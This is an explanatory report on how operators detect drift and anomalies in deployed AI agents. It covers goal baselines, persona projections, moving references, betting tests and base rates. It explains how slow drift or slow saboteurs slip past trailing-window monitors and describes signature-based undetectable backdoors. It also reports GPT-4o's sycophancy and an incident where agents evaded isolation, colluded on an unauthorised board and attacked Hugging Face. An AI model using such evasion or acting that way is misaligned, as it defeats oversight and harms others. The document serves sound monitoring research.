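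Suppose that when the coding assistant is fixing a failing test, its actions are usually 50% reading files, 30% running tests and 20% writing. When it is drafting a letter, they are usually 20% reading, 50% writing and 30% searching the web. An agent with the second pattern has a JS divergence of 0.27 nats from the first baseline and zero from the second. Its behaviour is suspicious only if it is supposed to be fixing the test.

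This solves the problem of the legal letter as long as the stated goal is correct. A hijacked agent could state a new goal that matches what it is about to do. MI9 is therefore designed to accept a new goal only if the agent's pattern of behaviour and outside information support it. For the letter, the outside information might be the programmer's request. Somebody still has to decide how much support is enough.

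A goal with few past runs has no reliable baseline. Wang and colleagues propose borrowing one from a similar goal, setting cautious thresholds until more data arrive, or falling back on general anomaly detection. The last option means using marginal normality again, on the requests where it works worst. For example, if nobody has asked the assistant for a sonnet before, the first one it writes will look anomalous simply because the goal is new.

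The published evaluation gives little evidence of how well the baselines work. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations in 1,033 artificial scenarios, but this score is for the whole framework, which also includes permissions and fixed rules about the order of actions. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios and activity logs and also judged the results. The reported "false positive rate" is the share of alarms that were false, so an operator can't use it alone to estimate how many harmless runs would set off an alarm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing on live systems.

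### Distance from a default persona

A general-purpose model may handle thousands of different tasks in much the same character, that of the helpful assistant its training produces. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model has moved from that character. This offers a way to define normal behaviour without listing ordinary tasks.

They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model helped them to write 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a ghost, with five instructions for each. The models answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role, and another 1,200 as their ordinary selves. Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each set of replies, after discarding those in which the model had not adopted the role. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two means:

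v = μ_default − μ_roles

A new reply's score is h · v, the projection of its mean activation h onto this direction v. A high score means the model is close to its default character.

The calculation needs no gradients, but it needs examples of behaviour that isn't the default. Like the second distribution in a density ratio, the roles define what the assistant is compared with. A different set of roles could change the axis's direction.

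To see when three models leave their default assistant character, researchers had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to that character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user sought emotional support or pressed them about their own nature. Real users might behave differently from simulated ones.

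The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis, so a fixed threshold would flag some subjects far more often than others. A counselling service would need a different threshold from a coding assistant, so using the axis still requires conditional normality.

The sonnet and the legal letter might be classified differently here too. "Poet" was among the roles least similar to the default in two of the three models, while "lawyer" was close to it. Requests for a particular literary voice also tended to move models away from the assistant, whereas requests to edit a text did not. Neither finding establishes this difference, because writing a sonnet is not the same as playing a poet, and the writing conversations stayed in the normal range on average.

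Distance from the default character is only moderately related to harm. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, had it answer one harmless question, and then asked it something harmful. The correlation between its position after the first answer and its rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the role mattered a lot. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

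A normal score does not guarantee normal behaviour either. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and its score fell. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought the score back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, the model refused only half the time.

The main use of the axis so far has been to correct models. Whenever the projection falls below a limit, a method called activation capping raises it to that limit. This reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues suggest that the projection could also be used to monitor deployed models, but they leave this to future work. An operator who tried it would need a different limit for alarms, because the capping limit is close to the average for ordinary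 assistant replies and would flag roughly half of them. The operator would still miss any fault that leaves the model's character unchanged, such as a help-desk model politely denying every refund.

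## What happens to the reference when normal behaviour changes?

A help-desk operator might save 200 ordinary replies in March as the reference for normal behaviour. By October, the provider may have replaced the model, staff may have rewritten its instructions, and customers may be asking about different products. Many ordinary replies would then look like anomalies. The operator could replace the old examples with recent ones, but those may contain a fault that developed over the summer.

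### What changes, and how fast

New model versions cause some of the most abrupt changes. The daily checks with border inputs found about one lasting change per endpoint every five months. That rate is uncertain because only one change had outside confirmation, but it suggests that a reference tied to one model version may last months rather than years.

Editing a prompt can change a system's behaviour as much as replacing the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of both changes on a "judge", a language model that grades the output of other systems. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 1,500 replies and 1,500 summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Li then had Gemini 3.5 Flash score the same items, and separately gave the original judge a stricter scoring prompt. The table shows how much some of the average scores changed.

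| What the judge scored | Different model | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | +0.064 | −0.152 |
| Correctness of replies | −0.008 | −0.120 |
| Coverage of summaries | +0.071 | −0.193 |
| Overall quality of summaries | +0.048 | −0.230 |

With the stricter prompt, the judge gave only 26% of the summaries the same overall score as before. Li wrote that prompt to lower the scores, so a routine edit would probably affect them less. Even so, an operator who records only model versions could miss a large change caused by a prompt edit.

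Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory is not the same test object from one week to the next, even without a declared update. Agents need some of this change to stay accurate. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that answered 50 questions from their own databases and learned from each other, while the correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon became perfectly stable, but their accuracy on those ten questions fell to about 20%, the level of chance. Agents that kept learning were much more accurate, but their behaviour never settled.

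The mix of users and tasks changes too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompts, user populations, document collections, tools and refusal policies among the things that can drift after deployment, but it measures none of them. A model's position on the Assistant Axis depended largely on the user's latest message, which is indirect evidence that a new mix of requests could move the average even if the model stayed the same.

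Users also adapt to the model. If customers discover that the word "urgent" gets them a faster refund, more of them will write it, and the replies will change even though the customers' problems haven't. This cause is hard to separate from the others because the model's own behaviour has changed its inputs.

An operator who saves old prompts, instructions and memories can isolate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Resending March's prompts removes the effect of changes in what users send. If the operator also restores March's instructions and memory, and the tools and settings are the same, any remaining difference comes mainly from the model.

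### Fixed and moving references

Suppose the mean of a score drifts by 0.01 standard deviations a day, and there are enough replies each day that random error in the daily mean is negligible. An alarm goes off when the daily mean is at least 0.5 standard deviations from the reference. If the reference is fixed at its day 0 value, the alarm goes off on day 50, whether the drift comes from a spreading fault or from the model learning about new products.

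A trailing reference instead averages the previous 30 days. Those days are 15.5 days old on average, so the reference lags behind the current mean by 15.5 × 0.01 = 0.155 standard deviations. The gap stays that size for as long as the drift continues, so the alarm never goes off, even though the mean moves by 3.65 standard deviations in a year.

| Change in the daily mean | Fixed reference | 30-day trailing reference |
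|---|---|---|
| Drifts by 0.01 a day | Alarm from day 50 | Gap of 0.16, no alarm |
| Drifts by 0.03 a day | Alarm from day 17 | Gap of 0.47, no alarm |
| Jumps by 0.6 and stays there | Alarm at once, every day | Alarm at once, silent after six days |

In the last row, each new day that enters the window after the jump raises the trailing reference by 0.02, so the gap soon falls below 0.5 even though the fault is still there.

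A longer window catches slower drift, but sufficiently slow drift still goes undetected. For a drift of r a day and a window of w days, the gap is r(w + 1)/2. The 30-day window therefore misses any steady drift below about 0.032 a day, and an attacker who stayed just under that limit could move the mean by almost 12 standard deviations in a year. A 99-day window would catch the drift of 0.01 but miss one of 0.009.

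Helm and colleagues found the same conflict in their simulated agents. They used a control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement falls too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. With a fixed reference from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents kept learning, although nothing was wrong. Using the latest 200 steps as the reference avoided most of these false alarms.

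They then turned one of the five agents into a saboteur that answered the others' questions with a meaningless phrase. The moving chart clearly detected the attack when the saboteur went from never doing this to 75% of the time within 10 steps. When the same increase took 800 steps, the measurements stayed mostly within the limits. The slow attack did more lasting damage, since the honest agents' accuracy gradually fell and stayed lower.

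Adding up evidence over time, as CUSUM does, would not solve this. Once the window contains only measurements from after a change, the reference matches the new behaviour, and there is no difference left to add up. Helm and colleagues prove that enough saboteurs, acting slowly enough, can shift the system by any amount up to some limit while causing almost no extra alarms. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary.

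All of this evidence comes from simulation. The main runs used GPT-4o mini, but for the 100 repetitions of each attack, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula to save money. The proof assumes that normal measurements are independent and have a constant mean, which they acknowledge is not true even of their own agents. They also computed each step's position from the whole run, including later steps, so a live monitor would have less information to work with.

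However, the arithmetic of the trailing window doesn't depend on those details, and a fixed reference isn't an easy alternative. After day 50 in the example above, its alarm goes off every day, so the operator has to ignore the alarm or reset the reference. If the operator resets the reference every time the alarm goes off, it moves in steps of 0.5 standard deviations. After a year, the operator would have accepted seven steps, a total change of 3.5 standard deviations, without ever deciding to accept a change of that size.

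One compromise is to keep both references, using the moving one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to measure the total change. The operator could then reset the fixed reference only after a declared change, and only if the system still does well on questions with known answers. This check would probably have caught the slow attack in the simulation, because the attack lowered accuracy. It takes more work than computing a divergence score, since somebody has to keep the answers correct.

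### Testing every day

Repeated testing causes false alarms even when nothing changes. If the operator runs an independent two-sample test every day at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% within two weeks, and the operator can expect about 18 in a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap, because a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if the operator repeats it indefinitely.

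For a year of daily tests, the Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level from 5% to 0.014%, making the tests much less sensitive. It also requires a planned number of tests, so it doesn't work for a system with no set end date.

Li measured how often repeated testing raised false alarms on streams of judge scores in which nothing changed. The test compared recent scores with a baseline after every new observation, at a significance level of 5%. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams of replies and 67% of the streams of summaries. On streams of replies where the judge did change, it always raised an alarm, but in 16 of 60 cases the alarm came before the change.

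### Betting that something has changed

A sequential test based on betting avoids this problem. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new observation. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and no strategy can increase the stake on average, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

Suppose the help desk normally refers 10% of customers to a human colleague, and the operator bets that the rate has risen to 20%. A referral is twice as likely at the higher rate (0.2/0.1), so it doubles the stake. Any other reply multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

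0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1

If the next ten replies include four referrals, the stake grows to about 7.9. If the true referral rate is 20%, the stake typically takes about 67 replies to reach 20.

For a false-positive rate of α, the operator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%. This rate applies to the whole test, however often the operator checks the stake. This is because if the stake had more than a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 on an unchanged system, somebody who stopped betting at that moment would finish with more than the starting stake of 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality. The stake is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. Many papers call it an e-process, a slightly broader term that also covers games whose odds are worse than fair.

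*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports that one such test had a false-positive rate of 4.2% over 500 observations, even though the tester could stop at the most favourable moment. The paper also warns that a badly chosen bet can make the test powerless. In the help-desk example, if referrals fell from 10% to 5%, the bet on an increase would lose about 7% of its stake per reply. The operator can split the stake equally between a rise and a fall, and the combined bet remains fair. Each half then has to grow about 40-fold to raise an alarm on its own, which takes slightly more evidence than a single bet would need.

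The guarantee holds only while the conditions behind the odds hold. The method in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which detects a compromised server leaking a model's weights, requires calibration and monitoring to use the same model, hardware, serving software and distribution of prompts. The calibration responses must also come from a period when the server was known not to be compromised. A hardware upgrade could therefore end the guarantee even if users noticed no difference.

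Betting tests also don't solve the problem of a moving reference. They limit alarms when nothing has changed, but a good test will eventually detect any lasting change, including a legitimate one.

### A betting test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to whole language models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each response a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. If the two scores for a prompt are b and b′, the stake is multiplied by

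[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to find where the two models differ. If the models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet is fair. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept, and a larger tolerance makes the bet harder to win. Because φ needs gradient training, this test is not training-free in the sense used here, although tests with fixed or simply calculated bets can be.

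In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two other models to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Its false-positive rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%. Each of those rates comes from only 24 runs, which is too few to confirm the 5% limit by experiment, so the mathematical guarantee is the better reason to trust that limit.

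The researchers set the tolerance by measuring differences they considered acceptable. Changing the settings that control how Llama picks its words shifted the distribution of toxicity scores by 0.0038 on their measure. With the tolerance at that value, the test still detected all five versions of Llama they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. For translation, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the shift caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama from a much better translation model in nearly all 32 runs, after only 100 prompts.

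A tolerance makes explicit how large a change the auditor will accept, but it doesn't distinguish an improvement from a fault of the same size unless the auditor also looks at the direction of the change. Richter and colleagues also say that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which rarely affect a general set of prompts. The test sends every prompt to both models, so the auditor can't run it after the provider retires the original unless somebody has saved enough of the original's responses.

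### When the judge changes too

Scores for toxicity or helpfulness often come from another model, the judge, which can also change. A fall in the help desk's scores may mean that its replies got worse or that the judge became stricter. Li distinguishes these cases with an "anchor set", a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. The current judge scores one of these items at regular intervals, and a betting test checks whether the average gap between its scores and the human ones has changed. A change in the help desk can't affect this gap because the items and their human scores don't depend on the help desk.

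For replies, the judge gives five separate scores, and the test bets on both a rise and a fall in each. Each of the ten stakes raises an alarm only when it reaches 100, which keeps the overall false-positive rate below 10%. The size of each bet is calculated from simple averages of earlier gaps, so the test needs no gradient training.

This test used 200 anchors and rescored one after every five replies. Li compared it with the repeated test described above and with Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM. The Page-Hinkley threshold came from 60 unchanged streams. Each stream in the comparison contained 1,200 replies, and the judge changed after the 300th.

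| Test | False alarms | New judge detected | Stricter prompt detected | Median delay for new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% | 97% | 97% | 498 replies |
| Repeated ordinary test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 130 replies |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 555 replies |

The betting test was slow, with a delay of 498 replies, more than half of those left in the stream. Its detection rate also depended on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 replies, it detected the new judge in only 7% of runs.

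Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In a test with a large artificial drop in the judge's scores, the monitor with the smaller anchor set attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product's alarm went off first. With 200 anchors, it never made this mistake. For the stricter prompt, the monitor correctly detected the change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs, half of which also contained a real fault in the product. This required a rule to wait up to 300 replies for the anchor alarm before attributing the change to the product. When both alarms go off within that time, the monitor reports only a change in the judge, so the operator still has to check the product.

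Li had real judges score existing collections of text, but assembled the streams and inserted the changes, so the results do not come from a live service. The human scores can also become outdated. If the shop changes its refund policy, an answer that people scored as correct last year may now be wrong, and somebody has to score the anchors again.

### Agents that learn

Even an unchanged agent can take a different route to the same result each time, so the operator has to measure this ordinary variation before calling anything drift. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose recording at least 500 runs of each high-risk agent, turning its written reasoning into vectors and averaging them. The monitor then compares this average with the average from the agent's latest 100 runs, using one minus their cosine similarity as the distance.

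A common shortcut sets the threshold too low. It splits the 500 reference runs into two halves and measures how far apart their averages are by chance. The variance of that difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, but the deployed monitor compares 500 runs with 100, which gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, or 50% more. With vectors of 128 numbers, chance distances differ little from one sample to the next, so the extra variance pushes most unchanged agents over the threshold. In the simulation, the shortcut flagged about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents when it should have flagged 5%.

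The remedy is to repeatedly draw random samples of 500 and 100 from the reference runs and set the threshold from the distances between each pair. With this threshold, the monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven altered ones. But the test used artificial vectors and no language model, and the alterations were large. The 5% false-alarm rate also applies to each check, so independent daily checks of an unchanged agent would still produce about 18 false alarms a year.

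When the provider releases a new model version, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending the agent, discarding its reference and recording a new one. If an endpoint changes about every five months, an operator would have to do this two or three times a year for each high-risk agent. Any fault in the new version would also count as normal under the new reference, so the agent has to pass separate behavioural tests before it returns to service.

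When an agent's memory changes gradually, there is no obvious moment to reset the reference. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer-support agent, Alice, that learns from thousands of conversations to offer partial refunds beyond company policy. The paper proposes treating this as part of the agent's history instead of as an anomaly, and saving versions of its memory so that staff can replay how the behaviour developed. This could help staff understand the cause, but the refunds would still break the policy. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements.

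Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and reached a similar view of how long evidence stays valid. They recommend measuring the variation between runs, renewing the baseline during use, and giving test results expiry conditions and a named owner. Baselines for separate goals, such as those in MI9, would need the same upkeep. None of these proposals has yet been shown to distinguish useful learning from harmful drift in a live deployment.

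### When drift becomes a "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count.

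Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for agents. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in their behaviour during use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This is their reading of the law, not a court's, and several of the technical standards they discuss were still drafts.

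The definition gives providers a reason to keep a fixed reference, even if their daily alarm uses a moving one. The legal question is how the system differs from the one the provider assessed, and comparing it with a 30-day window cannot show that. A provider could also document in advance how it expects the system to adapt and which measurements would show changes beyond that.

No single limit on divergence would settle the matter, though. Suppose an agent that screens job applications, a high-risk use under the Act, learns from managers' decisions. It used to pass 20% of applicants from every group, but now passes only 10% of those from a group that makes up 5% of applicants. The overall pass rate falls only from 20% to 19.5%, so a monitor could easily treat the change as ordinary variation even though that group's pass rate has halved.

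## What do an alarm and a silence tell the operator?

An operator who has chosen a reference and a threshold still has to decide how to respond to an alarm. How much attention an alarm deserves depends partly on the detector's error rates and partly on how common bad requests are, which the detector can't change.

Suppose the help desk now receives a million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is bad, meaning that it leads to a harmful reply. If the detector catches 95% of bad requests, it flags 95 of the 100 that arrive each day. It also flags some of the 999,900 normal requests.

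| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150,000 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The false-positive rate in the top row is close to LCF's averages in its backdoor tests. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, handling the alarms at that rate would take about 625 people working eight hours a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, five people could check them all, though more than nine in ten alarms would still be false.

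If b is the share of requests that are bad, t the share of bad requests that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, then

P(bad | alarm) = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

At a false-positive rate of 15%, catching every bad request instead of 95% of them would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 0.063% to 0.067%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of requests that are bad.

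This argument comes from research on computer intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the event is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false-alarm rate an operator needs may sometimes be unattainable.

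The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and a real operator will seldom know the true rate. If one request in 100 were bad, 6% of the alarms would be for bad requests even at a false-positive rate of 15%. Many of the false alarms would be real anomalies, such as the customer's message in Latin, because a request can be unusual without being malicious.

### Why a high AUROC hides the problem

The AUROC compares one bad request with one normal request, so it doesn't depend on how rare bad requests are. If the scores of normal and bad requests follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of bad requests at a false-positive rate of 15% has an AUROC of 0.971. A second detector that catches 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has an AUROC of 0.9996. The AUROCs differ by less than 0.03, but in the help-desk example an alarm from the second detector is about 140 times as likely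 to be correct.

An operator can see the difference by multiplying 1 − AUROC by the number of normal requests, which gives the average number of normal requests that score higher than a bad one. With a million requests a day, this is about 29,000 for the first detector and 400 for the second.

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on the mix of cases in the test. If a researcher tests the first detector on equal numbers of bad and normal requests, 86% of its alarms will be right. At the help desk, 0.06% of its alarms would be right. F1 scores are calculated partly from precision, so they don't carry over to live traffic either.

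### When a weak signal is still useful

Staff can use a score to decide which requests to read first, without treating it as an alarm. If they have time for 1,000 requests a day and choose them at random, they will find a bad one about every ten days. If they instead read the 1,000 requests that score highest on the detector with an AUROC of 0.971, they will find about 34 bad ones a day. They would still miss the other 66, but 34 may be enough for them to work out what is going wrong.

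That number depends on the bell curves. LatentBiopsy had a similar AUROC on one model, but if harmful prompts were as tightly clustered as in its tests, the top 1,000 of a million requests might contain no harmful ones. An operator should check what share of known bad cases reaches the top of a ranking before relying on it.

An operator can also use a weak detector to choose which requests get a second check that takes more compute, such as having another language model read the whole conversation. Suppose this second check flags 95% of the bad requests it receives and 0.5% of the normal ones.

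| Arrangement | Requests the costly check reads | Bad requests found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly check on everything | 1,000,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Weak detector first, at a 15% false-positive rate | 150,000 | 90 | 750 | 11% |

The second arrangement costs 85% less, apart from the small cost of running the weak detector, and produces far fewer false alarms. However, the figure of 750 false alarms holds only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both tend to flag odd but harmless requests, there could be as many as 5,000. The operator would still spend less on the expensive check, but staff could have as many false alarms to investigate as under the first arrangement.

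The operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. To see why waiting can help, suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and the detector flags 95% of attackers' requests and 15% of everyone else's. Each flagged request multiplies the odds that its sender is an attacker by 0.95/0.15, or about 6.3. The chance that the sender is an attacker is 0.06% after one flagged request and about 50% after five in a row.

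Waiting for several alarms before acting helps only if false alarms are independent of each other. A customer who always writes in Latin could set off five alarms in a row and be no more suspicious than after the first. Waiting also gives a real attacker time to do harm, so it suits cases where a single bad request does little damage.

### What the operator can infer from silence

With a false-positive rate of 15%, about 850,000 of the million requests set off no alarm. Five of these are bad, or one in 170,000. The rate before the check was one in 10,000, so a request that sets off no alarm is about 17 times less likely to be bad than an unchecked one.

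But the 95% detection rate applies only to the kinds of harm in the test. Suppose half of the bad requests are of a kind that the detector can't distinguish from normal traffic, so it flags 15% of them by chance. It then misses about 45 bad requests a day instead of 5, and a request that sets off no alarm has a one-in-19,000 chance of being bad. Silence is no evidence against the undetectable kind, because these requests make up the same share of the traffic that passes as of the total traffic, 50 in a million. LCF's near-chance results on hallucinations are close to this case.

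### A harmful act that differs by a few tokens

Suppose an attacker emails a company a false account number for a supplier, and the company's agent pays the supplier's invoice into that account. The agent then writes a 200-token confirmation, which differs in four tokens from the one it would have written after paying the correct account.

The kernel that counts matching positions gives the two confirmations a similarity of 98%. Two honest confirmations of the same payment could be much less similar if they were worded differently. Average log probability doesn't help much either. Even if each of the four tokens had a log probability 6 nats lower than the correct one, the average over 200 tokens would fall by only 0.12 nats. The help desk's standard deviation is 0.2, so this is a drop of 0.6 standard deviations, far below an alarm threshold of three.

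A detector that scores single tokens would detect a fall of 6 nats, but there may be no fall, because the agent copies the account number from the attacker's email and models usually give copied digits a high probability. STAR would give both versions a high score, since both contain a number that the model could not have predicted without its prompt. Comparing this month's payments with last month's probably wouldn't help, because account numbers vary anyway.

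The model's internal state might still contain a sign of the attack. LCF caught every injected text instruction in its tests, so an email that orders the agent to ignore its user could stand out. But an email that announces new bank details looks like ordinary business email. The company could catch the fraud more reliably by checking each account number against the one it has on file. This check needs no reference distribution, but somebody has to know in advance that a wrong recipient is a danger.

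### A fault inside the reference

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

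OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

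Evaluations of the update on fixed datasets generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process included no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions.

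None of these checks was a divergence measure, but the A/B test had a similar weakness. It measured a reply's quality by users' approval, and users can prefer a reply that agrees with them. A detector calibrated on replies from the new version would have had flattering replies in its reference data, so it would have treated flattery as normal and might even have flagged a blunt reply.

The previous version would have been a better reference, and a sensitive two-sample test would probably have found a difference from it. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and such a test would probably have raised an alarm at each one without showing which change was harmful. Similarly, the expert testers noticed that the model's manner had changed but did not identify the fault. The previous version may also have had a milder form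 of the same fault, since OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

After restoring the earlier version, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when measures such as A/B tests look good. The posts are the company's own account and include no measurements of how sycophantic either version was, so outsiders cannot tell how large a divergence a test would have found.

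### A fault that most peers share

An operator who runs many copies of an agent can compare each one with the rest. This requires no saved records and works well if faults are rare and independent, because most copies are then working normally at any time.

An incident in July 2026 shows how that condition can fail. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents got around these controls and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,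 2026).

If the operator had compared each agent on the board with the others, taking part in the attack would have counted as normal. This is an inference, since the published accounts do not describe such a comparison. According to Greenblatt's summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

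As a hypothetical example, suppose 40% of each attack participant's actions were unrelated to its assigned task, compared with 2% for the other agents. With 700 participants and 500 others, the average would be about 24%. The participants would be 16 percentage points above it and the others 22 points below. A detector that flagged the agents furthest from the average would therefore flag the ones that had stayed out of the attack.

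Whether the 700 participants stood out would have depended heavily on which agents they were compared with. They might have stood out among all the agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments, since there were tens of thousands and the 700 were at most a few per cent of them. But an operator might well prefer to compare agents doing similar things, and on 11 July METR found that the vast majority of agents then active on the board were taking part.

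The agents' faults were not independent either. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, and Greenblatt estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that messages from other agents influenced how the agents behaved and reasoned. 700 similar agents are therefore much weaker evidence of what is normal than 700 unrelated ones would be.

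Comparing the agents with their own past might also have failed. OpenAI later found in its records that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. A trailing reference could have risen with them and hidden the increase. A fixed reference from the start of the run might have revealed it, but only if somebody had already been measuring those behaviours.

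According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. Neither account indicates whether these tools used a divergence measure.

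The June alarm would count as a success in any detection rate, since real misbehaviour triggered it two weeks before the attack. It did not prevent the attack because its investigators did not recognise how serious the behaviour was. An internal team had also seen an agent use a message board in late May. OpenAI says that those who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. An operator therefore needs a way to combine separate alarms and observations, and a rule for who can stop a system and on what evidence.

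### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better reference or a more specific check could have helped in the cases so far. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

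They give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model that decides on loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change the last few digits of any requested amount so that the model approves the loan. It could then sell this service to applicants.

An attacker can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker's routine determines the output; otherwise, the original model does.

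A tester without the secret key can't efficiently find any input on which the original and altered models differ. The outputs match on every input the tester tries, so any divergence between them is zero. This works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

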